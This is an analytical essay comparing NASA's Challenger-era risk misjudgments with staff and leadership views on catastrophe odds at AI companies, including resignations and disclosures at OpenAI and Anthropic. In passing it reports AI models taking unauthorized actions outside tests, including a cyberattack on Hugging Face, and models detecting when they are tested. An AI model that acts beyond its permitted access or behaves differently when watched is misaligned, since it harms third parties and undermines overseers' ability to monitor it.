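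Dillon's *Close encounters* offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. People tend to take more precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they see it as a disaster they avoided. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for this difference in data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's description of their paper, airlines improved after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after those without.

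Leaders may find the same event more reassuring than engineers do partly because they learn about it from a summary. An engineer who takes a booster apart and finds black grease between the rings can see how the flight nearly ended in disaster. A manager who reads the summary learns that the Shuttle landed safely and that engineers are working on the seals. None of these studies compared engineers with managers in this way, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Researchers could easily test it by giving one group photographs of the damage and another the summary.

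### Power, confidence and control

Rank may also affect how much weight people give to their own judgment. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 63 undergraduates estimated tuition at seven US universities. The students then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. They didn't know that the advice was correct to the nearest $100. On average they moved 45% of the way toward it, which would take a student who first guessed $30,000 and then saw $40,000 to $34,500. Students who thought of themselves as more powerful were more confident in their first guesses and moved less.

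That study could not show that power caused the difference. In two further experiments, the researchers manipulated how powerful people felt, and those who felt more powerful again took less advice. In one of these experiments, they also gave less accurate final answers.

The effect was much weaker in a survey of 208 working people who were about to start a business degree. They rated their own power, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. The correlation was −0.09, so differences in power accounted for less than 1% of the differences in advice taking. The correlation became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. The participants were 28 years old on average, so few were likely to be senior executives.

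Going by these numbers, ordinary reluctance to take advice seems to matter more than power. Suppose a manager believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 and an engineer says it is 1 in 100. If the manager moved 45% of the way toward the engineer's estimate, measured in powers of ten, as the average student in the tuition study did, the new estimate would be about 1 in 4,500. A student who felt one standard deviation more powerful than average would have moved about 38% of the way, which gives 1 in 7,200. Power would therefore lower the manager's estimate by a factor of 1.6, while the average student's reluctance would already leave it 45 times below the engineer's. This gives only a rough idea of scale, because estimating tuition is a poor substitute for estimating the risk of rocket failure.

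*Power and overconfident decision making* (Nathanael Fast and colleagues, 2012) describes five experiments in which people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money. The effect disappeared when their power was not on their minds, or when the researchers made them feel incompetent in the area where they held power. The second exception suggests that a leader who has recently made an obvious mistake may be easier to persuade.

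Power can even make people feel in control of pure chance. *Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2008) found this in three experiments. In one, participants predicted the roll of a die and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it, though this choice could not affect the result. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2008).

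These findings call for caution. Many of the experiments create a feeling of power by asking people to remember a time when they had some, which is very different from running a space agency for ten years. A related claim is that standing in an expansive pose makes people take more risks. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested this in a larger study of 200 participants, the pose made people feel more powerful but did not make them take more risks.

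Research on executives suggests a slightly different explanation, which is that they expect to bring risks under control. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) draws on earlier interviews and surveys of executives, mostly in North America. These managers paid little attention to probabilities and much more to how bad the worst outcome could be. They also distinguished sharply between gambling, where the odds are fixed, and taking a risk, where they expected to improve the odds through skill and further work. A manager who thinks this way treats a high risk as a reason to do more work until the risk is low, which might explain NASA's statement that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the Shuttle carried people.

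This attitude is often reasonable, because managers can order inspections, redesigns and delays. But it also means that an engineer may be estimating the risk of the booster on the launch pad while a manager estimates the risk of the booster after all the planned improvements. Asking both for the risk of launching tomorrow with the current hardware would expose the difference. However, March and Shapira's evidence is about how executives talk and think about risk in business, and it does not show how much their estimates of a physical danger would differ from an engineer's.

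Promotion can make leaders even more confident. If 100 managers each oversee 20 launches, and each launch has a 1% risk of losing the vehicle, about 82 of the managers will never lose one. If an agency promotes only from those 82, its leaders will never have experienced a disaster and may credit their own skill for that record.

### When knowing would only hurt

Before Vaughan's book, the usual psychological explanation for Challenger was groupthink. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes how social scientists checked the launch decision against Irving Janis's list of eight symptoms of groupthink, including overconfidence, self-censorship and stereotyping of outsiders. Such a list describes a deluded group but does not explain why its members would want to stay deluded.

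The economist Roland Bénabou proposed an answer in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, colleagues share in the results of a project, and each can either take in a warning or put it out of mind. Someone who takes it in makes better decisions but has to live with the dread of what is coming. If they cannot prevent most of the loss, the dread may outweigh the benefit of deciding well.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Ten managers are running a project that is going to fail. Each manager who keeps investing in it costs every member of the group 10. Dread costs a manager another 20% of any loss they can see coming. One manager's total cost then depends on what the other nine do:

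| | This manager faces the facts and stops | This manager ignores them and continues |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine stop | 0 | 10 |
| The other nine continue | 90 + 18 in dread = 108 | 100 |

If the other nine managers stop, the tenth is better off believing the warning. If they continue, the tenth will lose at least 90 either way. Stopping would save the tenth manager only 10 and add 18 in dread, so not believing the warning is the better choice. If all ten reason this way, each loses 100, although they could all have lost nothing.

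Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. It occurs only when other people's denial makes things worse. When colleagues' optimism helps, for example by making them work harder on a worthwhile project, a person has less to dread and less reason to join in the denial.

In a hierarchy, denial spreads mainly downward, because a chief executive's decisions affect an engineer far more than the engineer's decisions affect the chief executive. An engineer who cannot stop a dangerous project is in the same position as one manager out of ten when the other nine all continue. But one engineer's denial adds little to the loss the chief executive faces.

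The model fits the shared acceptance of damaged O-rings better than it fits the thousandfold gap in risk estimates at NASA. It predicts that staff will come to believe what their leader believes, but many NASA engineers did not. It also explains the leader's denial less well, because the leader could cancel the project and avoid the loss. Denial makes more sense for a leader who would be ruined either way, such as one whose career depends on a program that cannot survive a long delay. The theory still needs a test of whether people at work take a warning less seriously when they have no power to act on it.

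### When leaders are right to discount a warning

Leaders may also have good reasons to estimate the risk as lower. An engineer might give only one or two serious warnings in a career, while the head of a large program hears warnings from every team, year after year, and can learn what happened afterward.

A leader might receive 50 warnings a year, each from a team that puts the risk of disaster at 1%, and overrule all of them for ten years without anything going wrong. If the teams had been right, the chance of such a run would have been less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The leader can fairly conclude that warnings of this kind exaggerate the danger, and that the average risk is probably below 0.6%. That would justify cutting the next team's estimate by about half, but not by anything close to a factor of a thousand. This reasoning also applies only to warnings that the leader overruled. If the teams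 fixed the faults they had reported, those fixes may be why no disaster occurred.

Leaders can also compare teams, and the most worried team is often too worried. If 20 teams face the same risk, and honest errors typically put their estimates off by a factor of three in either direction, the highest of the 20 will usually be around eight times too high. A leader who has all 20 estimates can see this in a way the engineers who produced the highest one cannot from their own work, provided the leader is equally suspicious of the lowest ones.

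Programs have to compare risks because they can't stop for every concern. Vaughan points out that NASA always halted flights to fix problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Its managers were evidently willing to act on danger when they saw it, but NASA lacked the time and money to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate.

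False alarms don't necessarily make people ignore the next warning. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha prompted evacuations in South Carolina and then missed the state. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found that when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor role in residents' decisions about whether to leave. But those residents were deciding about their own safety, and a leader who has paid for several needless delays may be less patient with another warning.

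Seeing the whole system should usually raise a leader's estimate of the total risk. If each of 20 teams estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that its part will destroy the vehicle, the total risk is about 2%, even though no team has reported anything alarming. Even a leader who thinks every team exaggerates by a factor of two should put the total at about 1%. NASA's managers had a wider view of the Shuttle than any of its engineers, so they were best placed to add up such risks.

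## Do staff and leaders at AI companies disagree about the odds or about what to do?

Staff and leaders at AI companies give similar odds of catastrophe when they give any. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill every human within ten years at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of a somewhat broader disaster at 10% to 25%. But several leaders won't give a number, and no published survey seems to have asked people at every rank of an AI company the same question, so nobody has measured how much their odds differ. Staff and leaders disagree more openly about whether one company should slow down while its rivals keep going.

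### The published estimates

The best-known staff estimate of the odds came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate in a video for a nonprofit that collects researchers' warnings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, gave a higher estimate at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

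*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg interview in which Amodei repeated a long-standing range for the odds of catastrophe. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives a range for Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

| Person | Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (staff) | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
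| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind (staff) | September 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind (staff) | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | 1 in 3 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (leader) | June 2026 | Collapse of civilization | None reported | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI (leader) | Reported September 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None reported | 10–20% |

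Only Hubinger and Turner estimated the same event over the same period, and both count as staff. Civilization could collapse without everyone dying, so Amodei's figure covers more outcomes than Hubinger's. If two in five of the disasters Amodei has in mind would kill everyone, his upper figure of 25% implies a 10% chance of extinction. His wording has also varied. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

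Commentators sometimes confuse the time periods as well. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) treats Hubinger's figure as the chance of destruction by 2030, but Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% per year and only about 4% by the end of 2030.

### Leaders who give no number

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but declined to give a probability, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). When an interviewer asked him in September about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate but called a risk of that size unacceptable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*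 (2026).

If Altman meant that answer literally, his threshold for stopping must be below 10%. OpenAI released a new model the same month, so he presumably believes either that the risk is below his threshold or that OpenAI could not remove it by stopping on its own.

Altman's public position on regulation has changed more than once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) notes that in 2023 he signed a statement on extinction risk and urged the US Senate to license AI developers. By 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about licensing but not about the danger, and nobody can tell which without a numerical estimate of the risk from him.

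Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for urgent action before human-level AI arrives (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). In January 2026 he gave even odds that such AI would arrive by the end of the decade (dig.watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026), but that is a forecast about the technology, not about a disaster. His colleague Lila Ibrahim has described the odds of extinction only as "not zero" (Fortune, 2026). Neither Hassabis nor Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, seems to have published a recent probability of catastrophe.

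"Not zero" could mean 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 3. Staff and leaders at some of these companies could therefore have estimates as far apart as those at NASA without outsiders being able to tell.

### Does concern fall with rank?

At NASA, management gave far lower odds of disaster than working engineers did. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, described the opposite pattern in AI, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," as Nolan reported. He was referring to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes," according to The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*. Marks was writing in a personal capacity and offered no data.

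He may be right about Anthropic even if promotion doesn't affect anyone's estimate. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, so its first employees were probably unusually worried, and early employees often become senior ones. Suppose the first 100 employees put the risk at 20% on average, and the next 900 put it at 5%. If most senior jobs go to the first 100, senior staff will be more concerned than junior staff even though nobody has changed their estimate.

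Some of the most worried people in the industry have authority. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his warning about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities. He expects humanity to lose control of it permanently if companies build it without much better alignment, and then most people could die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

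Google DeepMind may be different. Rohin Shah, who heads its work on safety and alignment, considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default outcome, according to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind AGI safety head doubts catastrophic AI risk by default*. He and Nanda might still agree on the number, since an outcome with a 10% chance isn't the default, though Shah's description sounds calmer than Nanda's "ridiculously high".

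The gap could be wider between an AI company's leaders and the executives of its parent company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of Google, its parent company, did not. Google's executives may be concerned without saying so publicly. Their estimates matter at least as much as those of DeepMind's leaders because they have authority over DeepMind.

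The staff who speak publicly are also a poor sample of staff as a whole. An engineer who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 has little reason to warn the public, whereas journalists ask even unworried chief executives for an estimate. Comparing outspoken staff with all chief executives could therefore suggest a gap that doesn't exist.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

People at many ranks of the AI companies signed the same public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Its one request is for the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers explain that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

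The statement had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement's page later listed 1,171, and Nolan reported that the number had passed 1,300 by September. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, as well as engineers and researchers without executive titles. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

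This is good evidence that concern about moving too fast extends beyond junior staff, but much weaker evidence that staff and leaders agree about the odds. The statement contains no probability, and it is a request for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

The signers' comments varied. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for ways to coordinate. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that people must slow down together to survive. Nobody has published how many people at each rank declined to sign, so the list can't show whether executives were more or less willing to sign than their staff.

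### What lies behind a 10% estimate

Analysts could estimate the Shuttle's risk from past rocket failures, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so any estimate depends on which comparison people choose. The record of past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, suggests a low figure, while the many less capable species that humans have driven to extinction suggest a higher one. Neither case is similar enough to AI to justify a number.

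Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives odds of 10% to 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also told CNN that anyone offering such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk argues that these percentages distract from what is really going on. It is fair to criticize their precision, but a lack of data is not evidence of safety, and a company deciding whether to build the system has to act on some view of the risk, even an unwritten one.

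A figure like 10% can also be an average of very different possibilities. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance to a theory on which the risk is 1%, and a 20% chance to a theory on which it is 50%. The researcher's overall estimate is 10.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%). A colleague who accepts only the first theory would estimate 1%. Because the two researchers agree on the risk under each theory, an experiment that helped decide between the theories would do more to settle their dispute than an argument about percentages.

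Other figures are conditional. Christiano was warning about what would happen if companies built superintelligence without better alignment. Someone could put the chance of disaster in that case at 90% and the chance of companies doing it at 15%, which gives an overall risk of 13.5%. A newspaper that quoted the 90% beside Hubinger's 10% would make two similar estimates of overall risk look like a disagreement.

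Even the wording of a question can greatly change the odds people give. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan describes, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of the AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the extra detail probably made the danger easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, declined to take part in one of the group's surveys because he thought the questions assumed a doomer's view.

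Surviving the next decade will be weak evidence about which estimates are right, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence about NASA's. Survival is only 1.11 times as likely if the risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 10%. Smaller events are more informative. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions outside the tests, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. People can count such incidents, much as NASA could count damaged O-rings, but they still have to guess how often one would lead to a catastrophe.

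The estimates are not independent, either. Many of these people have worked together, read the same arguments and heard each other's numbers, so the many estimates of "10% or more" are weaker evidence than they would be if people had reached them separately.

### Low risk today, high risk later

Hubinger called the risk from current models "low", according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). This fits his estimate for the decade, because he expects most of the danger to come from AI much more capable than today's. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

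If this year's models had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and the risk doubled with each year's models, the yearly risk would be about 5% by the tenth year and the total over the ten years would be about 10%. A company could honestly rate this year's models as low risk while its own staff put the risk for the decade a thousand times higher.

People could easily mistake this difference in time span for a dispute between staff and leaders. An executive deciding on a release needs to know about one model, while a researcher worried about superintelligence is thinking about the next ten years. But a company that reviews one model at a time, judging each against its predecessor, might never find an obvious place to stop, because each year's risk in this example is only twice the last. NASA's reviewers had the same trouble when they judged each damaged O-ring against damage they had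 already accepted.

### One insider's view of two companies

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks neither is acting responsibly, for different reasons. At OpenAI, he wrote, staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." At Anthropic, he found that people understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

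If Coxon is right, OpenAI's main problem is its estimate of the risk, while Anthropic's is how it acts on an estimate that staff and leaders largely share. More evidence of danger might change minds at OpenAI, but people at Anthropic who believe they are the most careful developers could conclude that it is even more important for them to win.

Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and his view of OpenAI is a generalization about a large company. Gao's comment and Pachocki's signature show that some people at OpenAI take the danger very seriously. Pachocki has also called for "extreme caution", and Altman says safety rather than business pressure must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if OpenAI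 had to pause.

Anthropic's own explanation is close to Coxon's account. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times, it argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate, making the industry less safe overall. Marks was less flattering, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors.

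### The case for building it anyway

Amodei argues that Anthropic's work, on balance, lowers the chance of catastrophe. If he is right, a person can believe the risk is very high, tolerate very little of it, and still want the company to continue.

Suppose a careful company's rivals will build superintelligence whether or not the company competes, and their system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company competes, it has a 30% chance of getting there first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. The total risk is then 17% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%), compared with 20% if it quits. Competing lowers the risk to everyone by three percentage points, even though the company's own system could cause a catastrophe.

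NASA could not have made this argument, since postponing the Challenger launch would not have caused a rival to launch a more dangerous Shuttle. The argument is serious, and it explains why someone like Hubinger can give odds of catastrophe that would ground any airliner and still work at Anthropic. But it depends entirely on the odds, and there are good reasons to doubt a company's own estimates of them.

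Every competitor can make the same argument. Three companies might each put their own risk at 10% and the others' at 20%, but they can't all be right. If all three carry a 20% risk, none of them lowers the total risk by competing, although each believes it does. Coxon told Axios that the mood at Anthropic sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead (*Scoop*, 2026). Exaggerating rivals' carelessness makes competing look much more beneficial than it is. If the rivals' true risk is 12% instead of 20%, competing lowers the total by only 0.6 percentage points.

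Joining the race can also make it faster. In the example, the benefit disappears if the extra competition leads rivals to cut corners and raises their risk from 20% to just over 24%. The careful company may cut corners as well. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that the pressure would eventually lead it to do so. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge suggests that competition has already changed what it is willing to promise.

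The public would also bear nearly all of the loss. The company's leaders would die in an extinction too, so they have a strong reason to avoid one, but they stand to gain far more than most people if things go well. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Such large potential gains raise the level of risk the leaders will accept and give them a motive to choose favorable numbers for the race calculation. Defenders can reply that the public gains from the lower total risk. That is true if the numbers are right, but nobody outside the company has agreed to them.

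Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies have more choice than the argument implies. He told Reuters that they are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. The example above leaves out that option. Suppose a company could instead put all its effort into a joint slowdown, which would cut the risk to 5% if the effort succeeded and leave it at 20% if it failed. This would be safer than racing, which carries a 17% risk, if the chance of success were higher than one in five.

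The companies say they can do both. Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. Shontell reports that Altman also alluded to a pact with other companies to let safety work catch up. Both companies still launched new models that month, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one. Irving described their version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot".

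OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after the unauthorized hacks, and resumed under tighter controls. This shows that a company can pause briefly without an agreement. OpenAI probably lost little of its lead in two weeks, so the pause is weak evidence about whether it could stop for a year without falling too far behind. It does suggest that leaders who blame the race should say how long they could pause, because their staff could then argue about a specific number of weeks or months.

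## What have departures and disclosures from AI companies shown?

People who left AI companies have revealed skipped safety approvals, contracts that kept former staff quiet, and a promise of computing power that OpenAI apparently didn't keep. None seems to have revealed an estimate of the probability of catastrophe that their company's leaders hadn't already heard. Most describe a dispute over how fast to move and how careful to be.

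### What OpenAI's board did not know

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had voted against him were set to leave the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, later gave examples. She said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two incidents. In the first, Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, it turned out that the panel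 had approved only one. In the second, Microsoft broke the rules by testing a version of the model in India without the panel's approval. Altman had never mentioned the breach to the board when an employee stopped a director in a hallway to ask about it.

In 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another of the directors, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Before the dismissal, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. But he also testified that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

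OpenAI's answer rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Both accounts may be partly right. A missed safety approval is a safety problem, but the directors may have cared more that they couldn't rely on what their chief executive told them.

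OpenAI's directors did not know that a product test had gone ahead without approval, just as NASA's top officials had not known before the Challenger launch that a manager had repeatedly waived a launch restriction. At OpenAI, however, the information stopped at the chief executive, Sam Altman, one level below the board, so a channel that carried every engineer's concern to him would not have informed the directors.

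### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024.

Leike had complained internally before he did so publicly. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, until they "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, according to Lawfare, described his team as "struggling for compute". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after its two leaders left. Fortune later reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close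 to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise set no minimum for any one year, so people could disagree about whether OpenAI was keeping it. It was also getting easier to keep as OpenAI's capacity grew, because it covered only a share of what the company had in 2023. After tenfold growth, it would have taken only 2% of the company's capacity.

Lawfare's explanation is that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The same facts would also fit if leaders had kept their old estimate of the risk but given more weight to products. A safety budget shows how much leaders will pay to reduce a risk, which depends on both how large they think the risk is and how much risk they will tolerate.

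### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

In the same week, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the provision. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and began releasing former employees from them.

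These contracts make earlier departures hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of departing employees had serious safety concerns, and 90% of those signed and kept quiet. The public would have heard concerns from only 3% of all departing employees and might have concluded that the other 97% were satisfied.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He believed this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, though he kept it after OpenAI changed its policy. According to The New York Times, he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and Altman agreed, but little changed.

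In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

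Kokotajlo also told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, the clearest example of a departing employee giving his own estimate of the risk. Altman may not have heard that exact figure, but he had heard Kokotajlo's argument, and a year earlier he had signed a public statement that AI could cause extinction.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

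Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he also sent the memo to some board members. He says human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said it had not fired him over his security concerns and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

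In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The company had told its staff and board but not the public. The intrusion makes the concerns in the memo look better founded, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him, because he could have been right about security and still have broken a confidentiality rule.

### Four departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

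Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He named AI and biological weapons among a wider set of crises, and described constant pressure, within the organization and in himself, to set aside what mattered most. Sharma wrote that he had worked on internal transparency at Anthropic, but he did not identify a decision he had opposed or a warning that leaders had rejected. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety. That same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, but Sharma's letter does not mention the change.

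10News' *AI safety shake-up* grouped his departure with that of Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week. Hitzig objected in The New York Times to advertising in ChatGPT. Her objection may be a good one, but it isn't evidence about the odds of a catastrophe.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He also wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building and that fear of extinction was not a fringe view inside the companies. His main objection was that outsiders can't see any of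 this, and he warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew the most attention. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development in response. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger replied in support of Coxon that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

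Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was competitive pressure combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said it was now "just a daily fact" that models detect when someone is testing them. He did not describe to Axios any specific warning that Anthropic's leaders had ignored, and it is unclear whether he had raised his objections with them.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up a large potential gain. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies, so it is hard to see his resignation as an attempt to help either.

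### David Robinson and OpenAI's culture

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is more specific than the criticism from others who resigned in 2026, and he was well placed to make it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he led the safety team's transparency work. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

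On October 3 Robinson announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Although he had written the rules himself, he did not think another one would fix this, because he saw the culture as the problem.

His main argument concerns iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He gave the breach of Hugging Face as an example and wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants.

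Robinson could be right even if OpenAI learns from every mistake. Suppose each year's lessons halve the number of serious failures, while more capable models triple the damage each failure does. The expected damage then rises by half every year (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If the damage per failure grew by only 50%, the expected damage would fall by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). So the dispute is partly about these two rates, which a company could try to measure. But learning from mistakes can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it.

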